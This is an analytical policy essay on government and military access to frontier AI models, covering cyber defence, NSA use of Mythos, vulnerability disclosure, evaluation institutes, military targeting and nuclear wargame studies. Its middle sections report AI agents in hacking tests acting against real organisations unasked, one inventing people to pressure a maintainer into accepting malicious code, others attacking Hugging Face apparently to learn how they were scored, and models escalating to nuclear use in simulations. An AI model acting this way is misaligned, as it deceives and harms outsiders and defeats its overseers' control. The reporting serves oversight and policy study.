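### Who needs access?

A hospital can benefit from Glasswing without having its own copy of Mythos. If the company that makes its patient-record software uses the model to find and fix a vulnerability, the hospital only has to install the update. This is why giving a few software makers access can protect millions of people, and why much of the gain so far has not required military or intelligence agencies to use the model.

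Anthropic's policy paper *2028* uses Mythos to argue for an American lead. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. That is a good argument for an American lead, but it is not yet an argument for giving the model to a spy agency, because Mozilla and Cloudflare got their head start when an American developer gave them the model.

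OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also relies mainly on private defenders. After consulting federal and state security officials, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to people protecting critical infrastructure. In June it began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the company planned to widen access to its most capable models with help from industry and government.

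The two developers disagree about how many defenders should get the strongest tools. OpenAI says that some people want to restrict them to a very small group, and that it prefers "responsible, trusted access" for more defenders (Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026)). Wider access reaches more of the organisations that need help, but also gives criminals more accounts to steal. OpenAI has also tried to relieve the patching bottleneck. According to ITPro, it founded Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help more than 30 open-source projects turn reports into fixes. The projects include the programming language Python and the download tool cURL.

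Government networks support the supply claim better, because Mozilla cannot search a classified system for weaknesses. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect classified American networks, was among the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview. Geo News' *Why is NSA using Anthropic's ‘Mythos' despite Pentagon ban?* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the agency was using the model to scan its own networks.

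*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official who said that the model found the flaws in a government test and not an outside breach. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) attributes to the NSA's chief the remark that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. tportal's *Anthropicov AI otkrio brojne sigurnosne propuste u Nacionalnoj sigurnosnoj agenciji*, a Croatian report based on *The New York Times*, adds that the test took place in a tightly controlled environment and that the model identified weaknesses without exploiting them.

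Either version supports giving Mythos to the people who defend classified networks. If it can find those weaknesses, a similar Chinese model might too, and only people with security clearance can look for them first. It also matters how many the government fixed, but it has not published a number comparable to Mozilla's.

The June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models also interrupted this work. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). tportal reports that the tests stopped and the agency was negotiating to regain access for limited national-security purposes.

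### The same access serves attack

An agency that can use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own networks can also use it to find them in other people's. In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was doing this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and help staff use it. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

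The report left unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or whether the NSA had used Mythos in any, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. If the report is accurate, a model that Anthropic offered to other organisations for defence also went to the NSA for attack. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* draws the same contrast.

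Offensive use could still reduce catastrophic risk. Breaking into a hostile government's network might reveal a planned attack or a secret biological weapons programme. But a government that discovers an intruder in its military network may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack, which could make a crisis more dangerous. A country can also lose control of its hacking tools, and the skills it uses to hack a foreign general's phone would also work on journalists at home.

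These benefits and dangers are separate from those of patching Firefox. Glasswing's success shows that AI can help people fix software, but it provides little evidence about whether the NSA's hacking makes the world safer.

### Vulnerabilities that agencies keep secret

Offence can also undermine defence directly. If the NSA finds an unknown vulnerability in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will patch it, or it can keep quiet and use the vulnerability to spy. If it keeps quiet, Windows users, including American hospitals, remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

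The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software vulnerabilities or keep them secret. The White House published the current rules in 2017. An agency that discovers a vulnerability unknown to the public is supposed to submit it to a board that includes intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how much damage an attack could do and how likely others are to find the vulnerability against its value for spying, military operations and police work. If the board decides to keep a vulnerability secret, it is supposed to reconsider the decision every year.

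The process lets defenders make their case, but it has weaknesses. The NSA runs its secretariat. Agencies can exempt some vulnerabilities that they obtain under agreements with contractors or foreign governments. The rules are also executive policy, which a president can change without Congress.

AI may also overwhelm the US government's process for deciding which software vulnerabilities to disclose. In the first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret. Anthropic reported more than 5,000 to open-source maintainers within months. If the NSA searched widely used software on a similar scale, a board that discusses vulnerabilities one at a time could not keep up. Anthropic's disclosure policy would not solve this, because it does not cover vulnerabilities that the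 NSA finds with Anthropic's model.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what can go wrong when a government keeps a software vulnerability secret. The NSA had known about a flaw in Windows for years without disclosing it, and had built a hacking tool that used it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry's creators used the tool to spread malicious software around the world, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. Earlier disclosure would have given those hospitals years to install the patch instead of two months.

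A developer could reduce this danger by requiring agencies to report vulnerabilities they find with its model to the software's makers by default, with a short deadline for any exception. Agencies would resist, because unfixed vulnerabilities are valuable for spying. Without a rule like this, giving an intelligence agency a better way to find vulnerabilities does not reliably make software safer.

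### Biological attack

Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker more than computing does. A disease spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise a response across whole populations, and much of the harm may come before they can. He hopes AI will help reduce the attacker's advantage, but expects prevention to matter most until it does.

The COVID-19 pandemic supports his view. In January 2020 Moderna, an American drug company, designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died worldwide. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the time in between. AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only a couple of days, although AI might also help plan trials or run factories.

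Most biological defences do not depend on giving frontier AI to soldiers or spies:

| Defence | How it works | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Laboratories test sewage, air and patients for unusual diseases | Public funding; health agencies could use AI to spot patterns |
| Vaccines and treatments | Scientists design and test them, and factories produce them | Funding, trial sites and spare manufacturing capacity; AI access for researchers |
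| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA check customers and refuse dangerous orders | A law that covers every supplier |
| Attribution | Investigators work out who released a disease | Government access to AI, including for intelligence analysts |

Attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, is the clearest case for giving governments operational access, because investigators may need to combine laboratory results with intercepted messages and other secret evidence. A government that expects to be identified has a reason not to attack, but attribution will do less to deter a terrorist who expects to die or wants the credit.

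Screening offers some of the best recent evidence of a defensive gain. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed some dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which then caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to remain harmful. This was similar to finding and patching a software vulnerability, and it did not require an intelligence agency to use a frontier model. The update protects only against orders to companies that use it, so a law requiring screening matters.

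Biology has no results yet comparable to the Firefox figures. Nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight the way a software company can send a patch to millions of computers. Given Amodei's emphasis on prevention, it is therefore especially important to know whether a new model would help someone cause an outbreak. A government can help find that out with testing access alone.

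## Does government access lead to better evaluation of AI risks?

A developer can ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but may struggle to tell whether the answers would help someone do it, because the details that separate a useful answer from a useless one are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, employs people who know those details.

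Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use that knowledge without disclosing it. They built a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, which Anthropic would have had trouble writing by itself. Anthropic then tested the classifier on artificial questions, so it did not have to show the government its users' conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught about 95% of the worrying questions and flagged none of the harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear power or medicine. The test used only a few hundred questions, and a real attacker might disguise his aims better.

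Governments also have intelligence about how foreign hackers work, which helps them design tests that resemble real attacks. A government institute can also test several companies' models side by side, including unreleased ones with their safety filters off. OpenAI would be unlikely to give Anthropic that access, but a private evaluator could make the same comparison if the companies trusted it. Governments' secret knowledge is therefore the stronger reason to involve them.

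### How the British and American institutes test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department. It tests models under voluntary agreements, often before release, and it cannot force developers to hand over a model or stop them from releasing one. Developers let it switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping hackers, so it can also measure capabilities that the filters would block in the public version. It publishes many of its findings itself.

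The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too has voluntary agreements to test models before release, and it focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but its parent agency later took the announcement down, CIO Dive reported.

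CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million, which would roughly match AISI's budget.

### What the tests have found

In one of AISI's tests, a model must break into a simulated company network and move across it, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the true success rate is nearer 5% or 50%. But the result shows that a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, which testing hacking skills separately would not show.

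AISI has also measured how long defenders have before open models match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. A comparison on AISI's *Blog* (2026) found that two recent Chinese open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

CAISI's best-known work compares DeepSeek's models with American ones. It tested how readily the models comply with malicious requests. It also reported in September 2025 that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. This helps businesses choose a model, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so a foreign reader might want someone else to repeat the test. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested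 Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### Agents that left the test

AISI got its most alarming result by accident, from a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It had given the models access to the live internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

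Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. Each model's rate of misbehaviour can't be reliably estimated from these numbers, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The design of the exercise was partly to blame. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. Some agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI is unsure whether the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

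Testing access therefore carries its own risks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and had no system for monitoring the exercise live. Its security team noticed strange traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. AISI has since promised tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and plans an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI.

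In September AISI tested for the same behaviour in a simulation, using a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the hacking filters off. The Next Web reported how often the model attacked software suppliers without being asked. OpenAI had instead replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts.

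| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: runs with an unrequested simulated attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks about twice as safe as Sol in OpenAI's test, but more than four times as dangerous in AISI's. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding gives a model less reason to attack anyone than a hacking exercise does. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was simply better behaved. The difference between the two results is the best recent evidence that outside testing adds information. But AISI published its result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late to help the first customers decide whether to use it.

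### Does testing require operational access?

None of these findings required an army or a spy agency to use the models in its own work. The NNSA could have helped with the classifier even if it had never used Claude for anything else, and AISI's staff found the July problem in an exercise. Better evaluation is therefore a good reason to give governments access for testing, but it offers little support for the claim that supplying them with models for their own work reduces catastrophic risk.

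IFP has a proposal that could link the two: the NSA would tell CAISI how much AI helps with its codebreaking and hacking. Real operations could show what a simulated network cannot, such as whether AI helps an expert get into a well-defended system faster. This is a fair argument, but it depends on a spy agency sharing what it learns. The NSA could also get much of the same information from a controlled trial that gave the model to only some of its staff.

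### When the customer is also the judge

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which made the NSA central to US testing of AI models. The order calls for classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

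The same order directs officials to help other agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to these models. The NSA already uses Mythos to search its own networks for weaknesses, and reportedly to hack foreign ones.

An agency in this position has reasons to bias its evaluations. If a model is very good at breaking into foreign networks, the NSA may want to use it soon and keep its abilities secret. It might even welcome a finding that the model is too dangerous for everyone else. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done either, but outsiders could not easily find out, because the tests are classified and the order lets officials share results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

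The 30-day window also makes it hard to tell testing access from operational access. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model during that time but leaves the details to a framework agreed with developers. The White House finished that framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore could not check whether the NSA may use a model for spying during the period meant for testing.

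A defender of the order could reply that the NSA has some of the government's best hackers, and that armed forces test aircraft before buying them. A separate directive, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, requires tests of the security and reliability of AI across the national-security agencies. These tests are worthwhile, but they protect the agencies that use the AI, and a surveillance system could pass them all and still be used against the wrong people.

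A government can also be a hostile customer, and a company in a contract dispute with it has good cause to worry about who will test its next model. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". In April the administration removed the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, after four days. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer, but the reason remains disputed.

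### What secrecy hides

By June, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that they included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its work helps researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own plan.

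Burns's replacement resigned in July. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. Some people hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money, while others fear the White House will soften or suppress its findings to please the industry.

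Some results have still been made public. The joint test of Kimi K3 appeared in July, and in October the company Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tried them on about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. CAISI had an outside partner in both cases, which may make findings harder to suppress, but Scale is not a disinterested partner because it also sells AI to the American military.

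Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed biological test could guide an attacker. But an institute can publish results without including instructions, as AISI did in its account of the July incident. AISI reported the number of runs, the models, the kinds of behaviour and its own mistakes, none of which would help anyone repeat the attack.

When Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended in June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the model's weakness was. A published comparison by CAISI could have helped outsiders judge who was right, but the centre had stopped publishing days before the suspension.

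### Tests that governments do not control

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for compulsory outside tests could move some of this work away from security agencies. Amodei compares it to the regulation of aircraft. The tests would cover four risks, and the government could block a model only on those grounds. The proposal also includes protections against political favouritism.

This would be better than a voluntary scheme that a developer can leave whenever it dislikes the results. But private evaluators have their own conflict of interest. If developers choose and pay them, they may go easy on those developers, as credit-rating agencies did when they rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the evaluators itself. The evaluators would still need help from agencies such as the NNSA, but the classifier shows that an agency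 can provide some of it without revealing its secrets.

Anthropic's four areas do not include misuse by the government. Nor is it mentioned in the titles of the roughly 100 posts AISI had listed by late October 2026, which cover criminals, hackers, biological weapons and disobedient AI. AISI's research on how chatbots persuade people comes closest, since a government could use the same techniques for propaganda.

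An evaluator could give a model a task that a security agency might set, such as sorting citizens by their political opinions, and record whether it complied. It could then repeat the test on the version supplied to the government, which may refuse less often than the public one. An institute whose director answers to a minister is badly placed to run such tests. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on behalf of Congress, would be a better choice, but it would need access to test the models those agencies use, including the classified ones.

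## What accident and misalignment risks come with classified military use?

Military AI can cause accidents even if the president obeys the law and nobody in the armed forces or intelligence services wants to spy on journalists. An AI model might give an officer the wrong coordinates for an air strike. An AI agent moving through a foreign computer network might attack a hospital without being told to. The hospital attack would be an example of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend.

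Most of these accidents would fall well short of a catastrophe. A mistaken strike can kill hundreds of people, but it endangers millions only if it starts or widens a war between major powers. The catastrophic risk therefore depends on how often AI makes mistakes and how directly it affects decisions that could start or widen such a war.

### Military use in 2026

Court records provide the firmest facts about military use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. In a related case, appeals judges wrote in April that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military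 operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The best-known operation is the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. In February, *The Wall Street Journal* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir's software. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. The Indian Express' *AI in warfare* (2026) noted that the government, Anthropic and Palantir had not confirmed it.

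In September, the appeals court came closer to confirming that Claude was used in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. It wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about a contractor's use of Claude in a "sensitive overseas military operation", but it did not name the operation (Martinez, 2026, *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*). The link to Maduro comes from press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record (RedState, 2026, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*). Claude's use in the raid is therefore likely, but what it did there remains secret, and it may have only translated or summarised documents.

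AI has played a larger part in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Unnamed sources told *The Washington Post* that Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Claude built into it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, as summarised in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). In June a senior Pentagon official said that the military had also used xAI's model Grok, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

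*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Those figures count every target struck, so they don't show how many an AI proposed.

### Why secrecy makes errors harder to catch

When a business uses the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic can detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and that it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot send out a small repair and must instead train a replacement model. If Anthropic learned that Claude misread a certain kind of map,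 it could warn the Pentagon, but it could not find out whether anyone had used such maps to choose targets.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment. One advantage of freezing the model is that soldiers then use exactly the version that passed.

Independent researchers can test only the public models, and their results may not apply to the models used for classified work. Claude Gov has different safeguards and handles classified material that the public version might refuse, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Researchers also cannot study what went wrong in a real operation. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a school and killed 165 people, many of them children, according to Iranian state media. Early reports did not establish whether AI had any role. To find out, an investigator would need the prompts, the model's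 answers and a record of who checked them, and the military would probably keep these secret.

Military users also work under time pressure. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Individual approvals may have taken longer, since planners had prepared many targets beforehand and many teams worked at once, but the pace still leaves less time to reconsider. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* quotes David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology, who warns of "cognitive off-loading", meaning that people can feel detached from a decision when a machine has done the thinking behind it.

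Accidents can happen without a malfunction. O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, the targeting systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Even a system that finds targets perfectly can help a government fight a longer war than the government intended.

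### Agents that broke into other people's systems

Because military accidents stay secret, the best recent evidence about how reliable AI agents are comes from developers' own accidents. In the largest, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

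On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Agents in a British government test that summer also acted against real people and organisations, as an earlier section described.

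These incidents do not give a failure rate for ordinary work, because several happened in hacking tests. But a military hacking operation is much more like those tests than like office work, because the agent has attack tools, permission to use them and a difficult goal. The National Security Agency reportedly already uses Mythos for hacking.

An AI agent straying into the wrong network is one of the more plausible ways for an accident to become a catastrophe. If an agent sent into an Iranian network wandered into a Russian military one, Russia might mistake it for an American attack. American officials might not know it had happened. OpenAI took a week to trace an attack by its own agents even though the target company was openly complaining about it, and a foreign defence ministry might not complain at all.

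Publicity also helped limit the damage from the summer's incidents. Other developers could learn from them, and both companies paused some of their training. An agency that had the same accident on a classified network might fix its own system without warning anyone else, so others could repeat the mistake.

### What happens when models play nuclear war

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how models behave as national leaders. Eight AI agents ran imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the study is mostly of historical interest.

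In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given a description of each option but no number showing how extreme it was.

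The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level or a higher one. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, whereas strategic ones can destroy an enemy's cities.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
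| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only the player whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents also happen in real crises, so a leader who tries to stop one step short of all-out war could still start one.

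No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when losing. The most peaceful action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it by far the most restrained of the three models. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Either explanation is a problem for a defence ministry that wants to test a model in peacetime and rely on it in a crisis.

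We cannot infer from the game how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. It was played only 21 times, and Payne wrote one side's leader as a risk-taker. The models may have treated the exercise as fiction, in which leaders who threaten each other usually end up carrying out their threats. There were no generals or allies to argue with them, and no country is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. No humans played, so we don't know whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, and changes in how the crisis was described affected them strongly.

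The games are better evidence about AI as an adviser. An exhausted president might ask a model for options, and these experiments give no reason to assume that the model would tend to advise caution.

### Human command and testing rules

The military's main reply is that a person makes the final decision. This is a safeguard, since an officer can reject a target or notice that a supposed barracks has a playground. But to do this, the officer needs time and information that did not come from the AI. The Decoder, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Maven also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike is legal. An officer who checks Maven's target against Maven's legal assessment does not provide much of an independent check. It would be safer for a second analyst to look at the original satellite pictures without seeing the AI's answer.

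The Pentagon also requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before their use, under Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, said in an interview for *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) that the directive lets senior officials review and approve fully autonomous weapons, although many people think it bans them. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report when it waives the safeguards, which could discourage casual exceptions but does not stop a weapon from being used.

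Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, identifies two gaps in the directive. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without passing a law. It also covers autonomous weapons but not systems that suggest targets to people, the kind the military has reportedly used in Iran. Another reason for doubt is the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which Rosen quotes as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Good testing rules are less useful if the officials who apply them have been told to hurry.

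### Is a careful supplier safer than a careless one?

Supporters of the supply claim can reply that armies will use AI no matter who sells it, so it is better for them to buy from a careful company. This argument is reasonable up to a point, because a careful supplier can train a more reliable model and warn the customer about its weaknesses. For example, Anthropic told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Those vendors may have had better models, or they may have tested them less thoroughly.

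Most of this care takes effect before delivery. Once Claude is on a classified network, Anthropic relies on the customer's promise to follow its usage policy and cannot check whether the customer keeps it. Careful companies' models can also misbehave. In the British test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unrequested actions against outsiders.

Suppliers can also be penalized for asking how the military used their models. The Pentagon justified labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly by complaining that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not show what the executive was worried about, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that use. A supplier that cannot see its model at work has to ask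 what happened, and this case may have discouraged other suppliers from asking.

The Pentagon has its own safety argument, which is that soldiers could die if a model refused to translate an intercepted message during an attack. In September two of three appeals judges accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the department tests each model before using it, so it can check for unwanted refusals then, without needing suppliers to keep quiet about possible errors.

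The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic is the most direct test of the careful-supplier argument. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so, because Palantir supplies Maven. If he is right, a careful supplier has little power to insist on anything, because the customer can easily do without it. But he was describing only whether the work continued, and there are no public figures on whether the new models make more mistakes.

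A better model can lead to more accidents if people use it more. Suppose a careful company's model makes half as many errors per task as its rival's, but officers trust it enough to give it four times as many tasks. It would then make twice as many errors in total. According to the *Post*'s sources, Claude had become a daily tool across much of the military by the time the Pentagon banned it. The habit of relying on AI probably continued after the ban.

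The argument would be stronger if suppliers could learn about failures in the field. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly keeps its models in the cloud and places engineers with security clearances inside the department. Rosen warns that the contract is not public, but these engineers might see mistakes that Anthropic could not. They would still need the Pentagon's permission to share what they saw with the other companies whose models soldiers are using.

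## How could an elected government use frontier AI against the checks on its power?

Executive misuse occurs when a head of government or a government agency uses state powers to escape legal and political checks. Unlike an accident, it requires bad intent. A leader who tries this needs help from soldiers, police officers, prosecutors and clerks, and some of them may refuse.

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break in and drag the lawmakers out, but that he had not done so. Within three hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law. Civilian officials can refuse too. In January 2021 President Trump considered putting a Justice Department official who wanted to help him overturn his election defeat in charge of the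 department. He backed down after the department's leaders told him they would resign together if he did.

The more people an illegal plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that everyone goes along is about 1 in 38,000 with 100 people and 35% with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another, and a leader can choose loyal helpers or survive a few refusals. But an AI that did the work of 90 of the 100 people would make the plan much easier to carry out and keep secret.

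### Amodei's four tools

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four uses of AI that he thinks favour autocracy: surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice. He is describing AI more powerful than today's, and some of these uses are closer to being possible than others.

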